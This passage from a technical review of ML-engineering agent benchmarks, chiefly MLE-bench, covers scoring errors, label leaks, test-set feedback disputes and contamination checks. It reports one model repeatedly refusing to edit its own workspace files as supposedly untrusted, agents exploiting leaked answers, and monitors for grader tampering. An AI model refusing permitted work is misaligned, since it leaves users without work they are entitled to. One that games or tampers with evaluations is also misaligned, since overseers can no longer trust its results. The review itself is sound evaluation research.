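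Bespoke Labs measured this habit more directly. They sampled 200 rounds of work from each of nine models and had a language model identify the rounds in which the agent only adjusted the settings of an existing method. These made up 55.5% of rounds for GPT-5.6 Sol, 27.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 7.0% for Claude Fable 5.1. The real difference is probably smaller, because a round ends with a submission and the Claude models sometimes tested several settings privately before submitting. Models that submitted more often did not score higher.

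A single good idea can improve an agent's score as much as many rounds of adjustment. Bespoke Labs condensed the lessons of earlier runs into a one-sentence hint for each of 22 tasks. With the hint, Claude Opus 5's average test score after 200 turns rose from 0.441 to 0.547, on a scale where a strong reference solution typically gets 0.5. Muse Spark's rose from 0.403 to 0.447, close to the 0.449 it had reached after a full-length run without a hint.

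Agents can also abandon a good idea too soon. The agent built by Hambardzumyan and colleagues avoided this in the competition on magnetic interactions in molecules. It gave a promising neural network a second quantity to predict, which should have helped the network learn, but the validation score got worse. A simple rule based on that score would have discarded the change. The agent instead read the logs and saw that training had taken 15 minutes of the nine hours available and that the error was still falling. It trained a larger network for longer and reached bronze-medal level, then reached gold after further changes. None of the earlier agents in the comparison had won a medal on this task.

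### Validation scores that mislead

In AIDE and many similar scaffolds, the agent writes the code that calculates its own validation score. An error in that code can be worse than a crash, because the agent gets no sign that something is wrong.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues document a scoring error in a competition where entrants predict which of two chatbot answers people will prefer, or whether they will call it a tie. The metric, log loss, measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the outcomes, and 0 is a perfect score. The agent's program stored the correct answers as names, such as "winner_model_a", but set up the scoring function for the numbers 0, 1 and 2. None of the answers matched, so the function returned 0.0 whatever the predictions were. An agent that always builds on its best-scoring program would keep this one until the end and submit it, because no program can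 score better than 0.

The validation score can also be wrong when the code runs as intended. The validation set may be too small, or it may differ from the test set in an important way. The training and validation data may overlap. For example, if an agent splits the lung-function data by row instead of by patient, the validation score will be much better than the test score. An agent can cause a similar problem by using all the labels to choose informative columns before it sets aside the validation data.

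Nobody appears to have counted how often agents make these mistakes. They are hard to detect from results alone, since an overlap, a small validation set and bad luck all produce the same symptom, a test score below the validation score.

### Choosing the wrong program

An agent may finish with dozens of working programs, but it can submit the predictions of only one. It usually picks the program with the best validation score, and the best of many noisy scores tends to overstate how well the program performs.

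Suppose an agent has written 21 programs that classify images. One would be right on 91% of new images, and each of the other 20 on 90%. The agent tests each program on a different random sample of 500 labelled images, so each score has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. The best program will score 91% on average, but the highest score among the 20 weaker programs will average about 92.5%, because one of them is likely to get an easy sample. If the agent submits the program with the highest score, it will pick the best one only about one time in six. Usually it will submit a program that scored more than 92% but is really 90% accurate. If it used 5,000 images for each test, it would pick the best program about two times in three.

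Toledo and colleagues measured how much such errors lowered medal rates on the Lite split. Their agents searched and chose a final program by validation score, as usual. The researchers then looked up the test score of every program each agent had written. If the agents had submitted the program with the best test score, their medal rates would have been 9 to 13 percentage points higher. The researchers' new editing steps had added less than six points, so choosing the final program better could raise medal rates more than writing better programs.

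When agents could use test scores throughout the search, their medal rate was higher than in normal runs by 9.4 points with Monte Carlo tree search, 12.4 with evolutionary search, 15 with greedy search and 16.6 with the original AIDE. Choosing a better final solution accounted for the whole gain with the first two methods and more than 60% of it with the last two, which are both greedy. In a greedy search, a misleading score can also misdirect the rest of the search.

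Even a perfect selection method could not capture all of this gain. The best test score is also the highest of many noisy scores, so some of that program's advantage is luck with the particular test examples. On a small test set, one of several equally good programs may pass the medal threshold by chance, and no one could tell which from the training data.

Submitting more than one program is a partial remedy. Toledo and colleagues found that taking the best test result among an agent's three highest-ranked programs improved performance by about 10%. Human competitors on Kaggle have a smaller advantage of this kind because they can choose two final entries, while an MLE-bench agent submits one file.

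### Noise or overfitting

During AIDE's 24-hour runs, the medal rate implied by its validation scores kept rising while its actual medal rate levelled off and even fell slightly. Toledo and colleagues attributed this to overfitting. On this view, an agent that tests hundreds of programs on the same labelled data gradually fits them to chance patterns in that data.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues, a team with many of the same members, later disputed that explanation. They argued that most of the damage came from inconsistent measurement, because each program used its own validation code and often its own split. A program could rank highest because of a lucky split or a bug.

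To test this, they compared two versions of their agent. In one, the agent's workers measured their own scores, as in the earlier experiments. In the other, the scaffold scored every program on the same examples and hid the labels. The table shows the average share of human entrants that each version beat.

| Who measures the validation score | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's workers | 43.4% | 56.8% | 56.3% |
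| The scaffold, on fixed hidden examples | 59.9% | 71.8% | 76.0% |

With their own scores, the workers gained nothing from two extra days. With fixed scoring, the agent kept improving, and the program it chose was only about four percentile points behind the best one it had written. (In their text, Hambardzumyan and colleagues give the benefit of fixed scoring as 13.0 points at 24 hours and 18.4 at 72, slightly less than the table implies.)

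Hambardzumyan and colleagues then checked for overfitting by choosing the final program either with the hidden examples that had guided the search or with hidden examples that the search had never used. Choosing with the unused examples should have worked much better if the agent had been adapting its programs to the others, but it made little difference. This is good evidence that overfitting was minor in these runs, though they expect that it could become a problem with more computing power. The comparison does not show which part of the new procedure helped most, because the procedure fixed the split, hid the labels and replaced the agents' own scoring code all at once.

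Fixed scoring can also fail. If the scaffold split the lung-function data by row, every program would get the same misleading advantage, and the agent would reliably choose the wrong program.

Foster and colleagues adopted fixed hidden scoring for their AIRS-Bench agent. In their experiment, choosing each new program by its test score instead of its validation score raised the average result only from 0.748 to 0.759, so better measurement at this step of the search would help little.

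Brilliantov and colleagues narrowed the gap between the program an agent chose and the best one it had produced, without hiding anything from the agent. They measured this gap using the GLM 5.2 language model on 29 tasks. When a scaffold ran a series of independent sessions and chose among their results, the choice fell 6.8 percentile points short of the best program. With Malena, which runs a single long session, it fell 1.9 points short. Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that this is because Malena reuses the same validation code across attempts, which makes its scores easier to compare.

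Adding more agents can make it harder to choose the best program. In a test on 14 tasks, Brilliantov and colleagues ran three Malena sessions at once and let them send each other messages. The best programs from these runs would have won medals in 53.0% of cases, but the programs the system chose won only 33.3%. A single session won medals in 55.7% of cases.

### Six failed runs in 1GC-7RC

Agents now fail outright so rarely that researchers can describe each failure. Kampa and colleagues ran seven agents five times on each of seven tasks, and only six of the 245 runs ended without a score.

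Three of the six had working models that the benchmark could not load. Claude Sonnet 4.6 (twice) and Claude Opus 4.6 (once) had used a PyTorch function that makes networks run faster. The function adds a prefix to the name of every stored weight, and the benchmark's evaluation script rejects unexpected names. Four other agents used the same function without this error, so Kampa and colleagues blame the agents. The error would not have changed the scores on a benchmark that grades prediction files, because the models' predictions were unaffected.

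Qwen 3.6 Plus had two failures in its own code. In the first, the same PyTorch function crashed every script the agent started. The agent tried to delete the offending line, but each edit failed because the spacing in its command did not match the file. In the second, the agent was training a model to outline objects in photographs. It randomly changed the colours of the training photographs, a common way to make a model more robust, but it also applied the change to the answer images, which crashed the program. The agent found the mistake and wrote three corrected scripts, but none finished within the 80-minute limit.

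The sixth failure was Claude Opus 4.7's refusal to edit files in its own workspace. In early trials, it sometimes mistook them for untrusted third-party code and said they needed a security review. Kampa and colleagues then told every agent in its instructions that the files were its own. Opus 4.7 still refused in one of its 35 runs, on an image-classification task.

Kampa and colleagues also list protocol violations, such as using the internet or getting around the time limit, as a characteristic failure, but none of the six failures is of this kind. They may mean the three unreadable models, which the agents did not save in the way the rules required.

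Failed runs do not lower an agent's score on 1GC-7RC, because the average covers only successful runs. Sonnet 4.6's result on the language-modelling task, for instance, is the mean of three successful runs and excludes two that failed. On MLE-bench, those two would have counted as attempts without a medal.

### Model, scaffold or environment

Opus 4.7's refusals are hard to attribute to the model or the scaffold alone. It ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold. The scaffold's system reminders seem to have contributed, since part of the remedy was to tell agents to ignore any that cast doubt on who owned the files. But the model mattered too, because Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ran in the same scaffold and did not refuse.

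Both the model and the scaffold affect how agents fail. With the AIDE scaffold, Llama 3.1 produced a prediction file in 46% of attempts and o1-preview in 98%, a difference that must come from the models. GPT-4o was tested in AIDE, OpenHands and MLAB, and the scaffolds explain why it stopped within minutes in two of them and kept working in the other.

Brilliantov and colleagues made the most thorough comparison of this kind, using the same hardware, time limit and language model for every scaffold. The largest improvement came from letting the model read files and run code itself. Earlier scaffolds had asked it for a complete program and reported back any error. Once the model had this access, nothing else added to the scaffold improved results significantly. They also compared Malena with four published scaffolds, including MLEvolve and ScienceFlow. Malena matched or beat all of them with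 every leading model, and MLEvolve had a higher average only with the smaller Gemma 4 31B.

In 2024, general-purpose scaffolds did much worse than AIDE, partly because the models in them stopped early or lost track of the task. The newer result suggests that elaborate scaffolds mainly made up for weaknesses that the strongest models no longer have.

Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, also attribute most remaining failures to the model. They studied 800 runs on 100 scientific research tasks, 70 of which have no numerical target, and identified 45 patterns of failure. They argue that most of these patterns come from agents not checking what they produced against what they found. They attribute this weakness to the models because the patterns appeared in all eight combinations of model and scaffold. The experiment is not well suited to that conclusion, because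 six of the eight combinations used Claude Code, the other two scaffolds ran one model each, and no model ran in more than one scaffold.

Some apparent agent failures are caused by errors in the benchmark. In the competition on toxic comments, the MLE-bench grader wrongly rounds every prediction to 0 or 1. The agent built by Hambardzumyan and colleagues beat about 8% of human entrants in that competition after three hours and still only about 8% after 72, while its average across all 30 tasks rose from 59.9% to 76.0%. The rounding is the most likely reason its score stayed low.

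## Leaked labels and agents steered by test scores

A medal on MLE-bench is evidence of skill only if the agent made its predictions without help from the hidden answers. A label leak occurs when the benchmark's makers leave answers, or information that reveals them, in the files the agent receives. Test-set feedback occurs when the agent's developers build a scaffold that grades prediction files during the run and acts on the results. Even if the files and scaffold are sound, the agent may break a rule on its own, for example by tampering with the grader.

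### Answers in the task files

In the benchmark's repository, Chan and colleagues acknowledge label leaks in four of the 75 tasks.

| Task | What the agent has to predict | What gives the answers away |
|---|---|---|
| Gesture recognition | the sequence of gestures in a recording | annotations that name each gesture and when it occurs |
| Smartphone location | where a phone was during a drive | log files that make a perfect score easy |
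| Kidney images | the outlines of structures in tissue | extra files that make an almost perfect score easy |
| Pizza requests | whether an online request for a free pizza succeeded | a column that reveals the outcome |

In the first three tasks, files that accompany the test items leak the labels. This is probably because the team took the test items from Kaggle's training data, where labelled examples often come with extra files that record the answers. A script that hides the labels in the main table also has to remove those files.

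Leaks like the one in the pizza task also cause trouble in ordinary data science. The column appears to hold information that people had only after a request succeeded, so it would be useless for judging a new one. Chan and colleagues recommend dropping this task.

An agent discovered the gesture leak. In September 2025, Operand Quant's developers noticed a perfect score in their agent's logs. The agent had opened the files for the test recordings, found the annotations and converted them into predictions without training a model. The developers reported the leak and published the log. The agent had only looked through the data it was given, as a careful engineer would, so a leak like this favours agents that inspect their files thoroughly.

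The four tasks with known leaks can add at most 5.3 percentage points to an agent's medal rate on the full benchmark, and less if the agent would have won some of those medals anyway. The pizza task is also in the Lite split, where one task is worth 4.5 points. Disarray, which the leaderboard marks as having used leaked test information, has a medal rate of 77.8%, 13.3 points above the best unmarked entry. The four known leaks therefore cannot explain its whole lead. The rest must come from test-set feedback, unlisted leaks, or a better agent.

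### Waiting for the second version

Fixes for the leaks and the other faulty tasks have to wait for the benchmark's second version. When it is released, the maintainers plan to archive the current leaderboard and label results by version. When jvpoulos reported the missing molecule structures in September 2025, a maintainer asked developers to proceed as if the fault did not exist.

That request is harder to follow when the fault is a leak. An agent that has come across the answers cannot ignore them, so its developers would have to discard the result or disclose it. Leaks also affect agents unequally, since only some agents find the gesture annotations, whereas every agent lacks the same molecule structures. And because the list of known problems is public, a newer language model's training data may include descriptions of the leaks.

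The second version does not seem to have appeared by October 2026. Brilliantov and colleagues, whose paper is dated October 1, wrote their own fixes for the leaks and other faults in the tasks they used, and published the code changes. This makes their results more trustworthy, but it also means papers now report MLE-bench scores on differently prepared tasks, which the maintainers had hoped to avoid by waiting.

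Without a new version of the benchmark, anyone could partly fix the problem by dropping the four leaking tasks and recalculating the medal rates over the other 71. This wouldn't require rerunning any agents, because the leaderboard entries come with grading reports for each task.

### How test scores raise the medal rate

Test-set feedback raises an agent's final score even without revealing the labels, partly because the agent can pick a program that scored well by luck. Suppose an agent has written 500 programs that would each classify 90% of new images correctly, and the test set has 1,000 images. If the programs' errors were independent, the luckiest one would get nearly 93% of the test images right. An agent that chooses by test score benefits from this luck because the same 1,000 images determine its final score, while one that chooses by validation score does not. Programs from one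 agent tend to share mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller, but even one percentage point can decide a medal on a crowded leaderboard.

Choosing submissions by test score rather than validation score would have raised the medal rate of Malena, the agent built by Brilliantov and colleagues, from 55.7% to 60.4% on 14 tasks. With three independent sessions per task, which provide more candidates to choose from, the rate would have risen from 52.4% to 60.7%.

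A scaffold can also use test scores throughout the search, which raised medal rates by 9 to 17 points in the experiments by Toledo and colleagues. An agent that uses test scores also doesn't need to hold back a validation set, so it can train on all its labelled data.

Every score a grader returns reveals a little about the hidden answers, even if nobody sees the answers themselves. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) calls this a slow information leak and gives the example of ARC Prize, a contest on abstract reasoning puzzles. By 2024, the organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden tasks and acknowledged a risk of overfitting. A scaffold with test-set feedback could give one agent 500 scores in a day, on a test set that may have fewer than 100 items.

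Learning only whether each program earns a medal is enough to raise an agent's medal rate. Suppose an agent's programs are usually too weak for a bronze medal, but each has a 10% chance of reaching one by luck. An agent that must commit to one program wins a medal 10% of the time. If the scaffold grades up to 20 programs in turn and stops at the first medal, the chance rises to 88%, assuming that the programs' results are independent. In practice they are not, so the gain is smaller, but this still amounts to reporting the best of several attempts as if it were one. Stopping at the first medal also prevents the agent from later replacing a medal-winning program with a worse one, as AIDE sometimes did.

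### LoongFlow and Disarray

A public dispute over these practices arose in February 2026. In *Add LoongFlow MLE-Bench Results (Open Source)*, hundredwz (2026) submitted three runs of LoongFlow, a Baidu agent that evolves a population of programs. Another GitHub user, AtrixTang, read the published code and objected that LoongFlow graded its programs against the test answers during its search. The test score influenced which programs became parents and when the search stopped. According to AtrixTang, the LoongFlow team had acknowledged this in an earlier discussion.

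AtrixTang argued that this was equivalent to training on the test set, and that such a score measures how efficiently an agent searches with access to the answer key. The comparison with training goes too far, because for two of the four search methods that Toledo and colleagues tested, test scores helped only by improving the final choice of program, and there was no sign that the programs had gradually adapted to the test set. But AtrixTang's main point does not depend on the comparison. Kaggle competitors have to choose their final entries without seeing their private scores, and engineers building a model for future data also have to choose without test scores.

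A third user, JunnHuo, pointed out that many entries come without code, so nobody outside the team can tell whether they used test scores too. JunnHuo proposed that the leaderboard show whether an entry's code is public and whether its developers state that they avoided test-set feedback. AtrixTang replied that disclosure would not make the method valid and asked for a separate leaderboard for such entries.

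The maintainer joe-needham answered that source code is optional but that the leaderboard already shows whether it is available, and accepted the LoongFlow entry on February 20. The maintainers also accepted Disarray, whose developers had themselves reported using test information. The leaderboard's column refers to leaked labels, but a later reviewer describes what the developers disclosed as test-set feedback. Disarray's code is not public, so outsiders cannot check either description.

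The maintainers then added a leakage notice to the leaderboard. By March 23, they had also moved LoongFlow and Disarray to a separate table of additional submissions.

### FM-Agent and KAPSO

On that day, a GitHub user called timeleft-- argued that the maintainers had applied the separation inconsistently. The user had reviewed the public code and reports for every entry and found two more agents, both still in the main table, that appeared to use test information. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites this post for the fairness concerns about the leaderboard.

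The first was FM-Agent, another Baidu system, which appears on the leaderboard as Famou-Agent. The latest of its three entries led the main table. The public repository contained one example for MLE-bench, based on the task about insulting comments. According to the reviewer, it graded each program on the test set and calculated the program's fitness, the number that evolution tries to increase, as

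fitness = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)) + m.

Here *s* is the test score, with its sign reversed if lower is better, and *m* is 0 without a medal, 1 for bronze, 2 for silver and 3 for gold. The first term always lies between 0 and 1, so any program with a medal has a higher fitness than any program without one. Suppose a bronze medal requires 0.950. A program that scores 0.949 has a fitness of about 0.72, and one that scores 0.950 has about 1.72. A search with this formula would directly optimize for the medal thresholds that the leaderboard uses.

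The FM-Agent team had said in an earlier discussion that its agent used feedback only from a separate validation set. The reviewer found no code for such a set in any of the repository's 86 recorded changes, and the program evolved in the example did not calculate a validation score. The repository's contents disappeared on March 15, after other users had raised concerns, but copies remained available. By the time of the review, the team had not published code that supported its statement.

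This is good evidence about the published example but weaker evidence about the leaderboard runs, because the team may have used different code for its submissions. BenMyoung, who was submitting a rival agent, noted that the public repository contained the first version of FM-Agent, not the version that led the leaderboard. The code is therefore most relevant to the oldest entry, at 43.6%. Logs from the graded runs could have settled the question for all three entries.

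The second agent was KAPSO, which the company Leeroo entered under the company's name, with a medal rate of 50.7%. KAPSO graded every valid prediction file on the test set and ended the run as soon as one won a medal, a rule its developers describe in their paper. This rule may help explain why Leeroo had so few valid files on the high-complexity tasks and why every one of those files won a medal. If the developers submitted reports only for runs that had won a medal, the other runs would count as missing.

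The table summarises the four cases as they stood in late March 2026.

| Leaderboard name | Medal rate | Reported use of test information | Evidence | Table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoongFlow | 62.7% | scores steer the search and can end it | public code | separate |
| Disarray | 77.8% | some use, details unknown | developers' own report | separate |
| Famou-Agent | 43.6% to 64.4% | scores and medals steer the search | public example code; the team denies it | main |
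| Leeroo | 50.7% | a medal ends the run | public code and paper | main |

The reviewer considered a search that follows the exact test score more serious than one that only stops at a medal. By that standard, Famou-Agent belongs with LoongFlow, and Leeroo's case is milder than either. The separation did not follow this order of seriousness.

### A separate table or more columns

The reviewer complained about incentives as much as fairness. Of the 28 entries in the main table, 15 had a complete public implementation, eight had published part of their code or other material, and five had published nothing. The maintainers treated entries that nobody could check as if they followed the rules, so a team risked losing its place only if it published its code or reported its own use of test scores.

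The reviewer argued that hardware and running time also affect scores, and that no experiment had shown test-set feedback to affect them more than a sevenfold difference in computing power does. The reviewer therefore proposed returning to a single table, with added columns for hardware, outside knowledge and test-set feedback.

In experiments on other agents, the largest gain from test scores that Toledo and colleagues measured was about the same as the gain Hambardzumyan and colleagues got from going from one GPU to eight. This comparison is rough because the task sets and agents differ. A user who buys the same GPUs can also get better predictions on new data. The gain from test scores doesn't carry over to users, because part of it is luck with particular test items and the rest depends on information that no user has.

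That is a good reason to keep the results apart, as AtrixTang wanted. Most readers look at the medal rate first and would easily overlook extra columns. But a separate table works only if the maintainers can tell which entries belong in it, and for many entries they cannot. The reviewer's list offers a useful compromise by marking some entries as impossible to verify instead of assuming they are clean. If the leaderboard did the same, teams would no longer gain by staying silent.

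### The pause in submissions

The discussion of Dalpha's Cobra Agent showed that even a cooperative team's account can be hard to verify. Dalpha had said that its agent chose its final file using only internal validation scores. When other users asked for evidence, the team published code that the agent had written for five competitions. In April, the user snl3576 found in this material that Dalpha's tool for checking file formats ran the benchmark's full grading command.

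Unlike the official validation server, this command returns the score, the medal thresholds and the medal. Dalpha replied that its tool discarded this output and that the agent saw only whether the file was valid. The team had started with the full command because it was easy to access, and had used the logged output for debugging early in development. The agent called the tool fewer than five times in some runs and more than 20 times in others.

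The published code is consistent with this explanation, because the tool returns only a yes or no. But the code relies on another function that Dalpha has not published, and the team did not provide the logs snl3576 requested. Nothing in the discussion shows that the agent saw a test score. The doubt arose because the agent was connected to the grader at all, and the team could have avoided it by using the official server.

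OpenAI paused new submissions in late April to ensure fair and comparable results, according to Jin and colleagues. Agents' use of outside solutions was among the reasons. Dalpha said it would update its entry once the maintainers published new criteria. In October, Jin and colleagues still described submissions as paused.

In May, warlockee submitted the Orze results with a disclosure at the top that the scaffold does not expose any signals derived from the test set to the agent during a run. This wording would rule out LoongFlow's method, but a developer could argue that it permits KAPSO's, because KAPSO's scaffold can read the medal result and end the run without passing any information to the language model. A stricter statement would be that no information from the test set affects any decision during the run, whether the language model or the scaffold makes it.

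### When the agent breaks the rules

Developers decide whether to give an agent test-set feedback, and an agent that receives it may not know where its scores come from. An agent can also break the rules without its developers' knowledge. To detect this, Chan and colleagues built a tool in which a language model reads the log of a run and judges whether the agent interfered with the grading server beyond checking that its file was valid, called an outside language model for help, or wrote the predictions itself instead of producing them with a model.

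The tool flagged up to 14.1% of the runs that had won medals. Chan and colleagues found that every flag was a false positive, so disqualifying agents automatically would have been a serious mistake. A false positive does little harm if someone reads the log afterwards. MLEvolve won 138 medals in its three passes through the benchmark, so at a rate of 14.1% a reviewer would have to read about 19 logs.

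The result is reassuring about the agents of 2024, but checking the flagged runs shows only how often the tool raises a false alarm, not how often it misses a real violation. Someone could measure the misses by inserting known violations into a set of logs and counting how many the tool finds. The agents were also much weaker than current ones, and an agent that struggles to produce a valid file has little opportunity to exploit the grader.

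The three questions do not cover every problem either. In the gesture task, the agent wrote a program that converted the annotations into predictions. It did not tamper with the grader, call another model, or label the recordings by hand. Someone applying the questions literally might therefore find no violation, although the benchmark requires a trained model to make the predictions. The developers noticed the leak because the score was perfect. An automatic alert for perfect or nearly perfect scores would be easy to add to the log tool.

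Some developers instruct their agents to look for leaks. *Spatial Atlas* (2026) describes a system whose prompts tell the language model to check for overlap between the training and test data before training a model, and to use the known labels if the overlap is large. The system also stores hints about leaks in particular competitions. Nobody has measured how often these checks find leaks, and *Spatial Atlas* does not claim that they find any.

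This case falls between the categories. The benchmark's makers are responsible for any leak, but the developers have told the agent to exploit it, so a medal won this way is not evidence that the agent can build a good model. A benchmark's makers would also benefit from running the same checks on every task before release and fixing whatever the agent finds.

### What each safeguard can catch

The table compares the main safeguards.

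| Safeguard | Label leak | Test-set feedback | Rule-breaking by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader and answers outside the sandbox | no effect | no effect if the scaffold can call the grader | prevents tampering and reading the answer table |
| Validation server that returns no score | no effect | prevents it only if there is no other route to the grader | stops the agent from probing for scores |
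| Reading the agent's logs | can reveal it | can miss it if the scaffold keeps the scores to itself | can reveal it |
| Publishing the scaffold's code | no effect | can reveal it, if this is the code that ran | little effect |
| Searching the task files before release | can remove it | no effect | removes one temptation |

Kampa and colleagues keep the grader outside the sandbox. This protects well against the agent but only weakly against its developers, who run MLE-bench on their own machines and get the test answers from the script that prepares the tasks. A scaffold that runs outside the sandbox can grade any file and pass the result in, which is all that LoongFlow's search needed.

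Benchmark maintainers could prevent this by grading on their own server and accepting one final file per attempt. For MLE-bench, they would also need new test data. The current test sets come mostly from Kaggle's public training data, so a developer could recover the answers even if the maintainers stopped distributing them.

Developers who want a more reliable signal than an agent's own validation score can legitimately let the scaffold score every program on hidden training labels, as Hambardzumyan and colleagues did. Such a search does not use the test answers, and any user with labelled data could do the same.

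Maintainers can also check an entry before they publish its score. In September 2025, OpenBlock Labs submitted an entry to Terminal-Bench (2025) that seemed to qualify for first place. The maintainers noticed that the developers had changed the time limits, which the benchmark's rules do not allow. They assumed good faith and replaced the score with a footnote until the team resubmitted. They also clarified the rules and wrote a checklist for approving entries. A changed time limit is easier to spot than test-set feedback because it appears in the run's settings. To use a similar checklist, MLE-bench's maintainers would need the scaffold's code and a log of every call to the grader.

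## Memorised competitions and borrowed solutions

An agent can get help with a competition even if its data folder contains no answers and its scaffold never calls the grader. All 75 MLE-bench competitions are public, and many winners have posted their code or described their methods. This material may be in a language model's training data, or an agent may find it during a run.

### How public material reaches an agent

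Memorised data would help a model most directly. In early experiments, Chan and colleagues gave GPT-4's base model, the version before chat training, the first few rows of the dataset from Kaggle's Titanic competition, and it reproduced several more. That competition is unusually famous and is not one of MLE-bench's 75 tasks. But most of the benchmark's test sets come from data that Kaggle published with labels, so a model could have memorised some of the test answers.

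A model may have memorised how people won past competitions. A winner's post might name the best pretrained network, the right image size and a mistake to avoid when splitting the data. An agent that has memorised the post can write its own program and train its own model without breaking any rule, but its medal is then weaker evidence of how it would do on a problem nobody has written about.

Agents can also get help during the run. Some search the web, and some scaffolds contain stored advice, such as a list of recommended models for each type of task. Public trained models are another possible source of help. In *CoMind*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) did not let their agent use datasets and models that Kaggle users had shared, because those users may have trained on the rows that MLE-bench now uses for testing.

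### Two tests of GPT-4o

Chan and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether contamination had raised GPT-4o's scores. One measured its base model's familiarity with each competition. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token and tends to give higher probabilities to text from its training data. They defined familiarity with a document as the average probability the model gives to the document's tokens, each given the tokens before it. If the tokens in a four-token passage get probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2, the model's familiarity with the passage is 0.6.

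They averaged this familiarity measure over the competition's main page and its five most popular discussion posts, which are usually written by winners. They then compared it with GPT-4o's score in the AIDE scaffold, scaled between the sample submission's score and the gold-medal score. They found no correlation between familiarity and performance.

This test could miss a real effect for several reasons. The model assigns high probabilities to a post in plain, conventional English even if the post wasn't in its training data, so the measure mixes memorisation with predictability. If the training data covered nearly all the competitions, the model's familiarity with them might vary too little to reveal a benefit. Competitions with large prizes may also attract more discussion and stronger entrants. The model would then be most familiar with the competitions where medals are hardest to win,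 which could cancel out any advantage from memorisation.

In the other experiment, they rewrote all 75 descriptions by hand to make the competitions harder to recognise, removing the competition names, all references to Kaggle and any text the agent did not need. Over ten seeds, GPT-4o's medal rate was 8.4% ± 1.0 with the new descriptions, compared with 8.5% ± 0.6 with the originals.

The difference of 0.1 points has a standard error of about 1.2, so a rough 95% interval runs from a 2.4-point loss after the rewriting to a 2.2-point gain. The experiment could have missed an effect that accounted for a quarter of the agent's medals.

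The rewritten descriptions also contain strong clues to the original competitions. The one for the molecule competition omits the host universities and the prizes but keeps the name of the quantity to predict, distinctive file names such as mulliken_charges.csv, and the row identifiers in the sample submission. A model trained on text about the competition could recognise it from any of these. The new descriptions are also much shorter. If that made them easier to follow, the resulting improvement in performance could have hidden a drop caused by reduced recognition.

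Chan and colleagues conclude that contamination had minimal effects on their results, but they make no guarantees about future models. Their caution is justified. Remembering a winning method helps only an agent that can carry it out, and GPT-4o often failed even to produce a valid file. Newer agents are more capable, and their language models may have trained on more recent write-ups, including other agents' solutions to the same 75 tasks. The code for the familiarity test is public, but outsiders cannot run it on most commercial models because it requires the base model's token probabilities.

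The team also tried to test Gemini 1.5 Pro but gave up because a filter kept blocking its output as "recitation". Such filters look for text that closely matches existing material. The blocked text may have been a memorised solution or just routine code that appears in thousands of notebooks.

### Checking for copied code

To detect plagiarism, MLE-bench uses Dolos, a program designed to find copied code in student assignments. Dolos converts code into tokens, ignoring variable and function names, then fingerprints sequences of 23 tokens. The similarity of two files depends on the share of fingerprints they have in common. Chan and colleagues compare an agent's code with the top 50 notebooks from the competition, and a similarity above 60% leads to disqualification and a review. None of the medal-winning submissions in their experiments exceeded 60%.

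Dolos can still match copied code after its variables are renamed, but changing one token in every 23 would leave no matching sequences. A borrowed strategy is even harder to detect, because it has no fixed wording. Suppose a winner recommends training a particular network on 512-pixel images, repeating this on five splits of the data and averaging the predictions. An agent can follow all of this advice in new code, and that code's similarity to the winner's notebook may be close to zero.

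Brilliantov and colleagues point out that Dolos can also miss partial copying, because its default score divides the material the two files share by all the material in either file. If an agent copies its whole 300-fingerprint program from a notebook with 3,000 fingerprints, the score is only 10%. They instead measured containment, the share of the smaller file that also appears in the larger one, which is 100% in this example.

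One study compared programs by its agent, Malena, with 1,350 human solutions to 30 MLE-bench tasks, a total of 924,750 pairs. It also compared human solutions with each other to see how much overlap is normal. A pair counted as suspicious if both its containment and its longest matching passage exceeded the 95th percentile for human pairs, and no pair met both conditions. Most of these pairs combine solutions to different tasks, which makes the typical overlap look small, but the check also covered every pair from the same task. The result is good evidence that Malena did not copy large parts of those public solutions.

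A second check measured similarity with a language model that represents code as lists of numbers, with similar code getting similar numbers. On the same task, Malena's code was typically about as similar to a human solution as two human solutions were to each other. Among the most similar pairs, where copying would show up, the Malena-human pairs were less alike than the human-human pairs.

Brilliantov and colleagues also argue that if a model had memorised the solutions, it should be able to write a good one in a single reply, but models do much better when they can run code and react to the results. This is evidence against memorised programs, but it does not rule out memorised strategies, because an agent that knows the winning method still has to fit it to the data and fix its errors.

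One example from the analysis shows how hard it is to identify the source of a strategy. On a task about grading eye disease from photographs, the agent Malena used its own predictions for the unlabelled test images as extra training labels, and it did this with two different language models. None of the other agents in the analysis tried this on that task. Both language models may have derived the technique themselves, or both may have seen it in their training data, and comparing code cannot show which.

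Nam and colleagues tried to check for borrowed ideas directly by using Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare the final solutions of their agent, MLE-STAR, with 25 discussions from seven competitions. Gemini rated the solutions sufficiently novel in all 75 comparisons. The reliability of this result depends on how well Gemini can recognise a borrowed idea, which researchers could measure by including solutions deliberately based on one of the discussions.

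### Looking things up during a run

Many agents on the MLE-bench leaderboard use outside knowledge openly. According to Jin and colleagues, MLE-STAR and MARS search the web while they work, and MLEvolve, KAPSO and FM-Agent consult collections of advice prepared in advance. ML-Master 2.0 stores lessons from its own earlier tasks. In March 2026, 15 of the 28 entries in the main table used outside knowledge, according to their papers or code. Ten did not, and too little had been published about the other three to tell. An agent can score well without outside knowledge, as PiEvolve did when it matched MLEvolve's medal rate, although it took twice as long per task.

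The case for allowing this is that engineers look things up all the time. Kaggle competitors read each other's public notebooks, and a company using one of these agents would have little reason to turn off its web search. A ban would mean testing agents under conditions that few users would choose.

A web search about a finished competition can return its winning solution, but a company with a new problem has no published solution to find. MLE-bench forbids agents from viewing other people's solutions, but Jin and colleagues found that developers whose agents search the web do not report restricting the search to material about other tasks. Developers who give their agents stored advice typically do not report whether they excluded advice from the benchmark's competitions. The leaderboard has a column for known leakage but none for outside knowledge.

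Excluding a competition by name from a search may not keep out its solutions. Jin and colleagues give the example of the AI Mathematical Olympiad, a series of Kaggle competitions. If the first competition were the test, a search that excluded only its name could still find a gold-medal notebook from the second that reuses code from the winning solution to the first.

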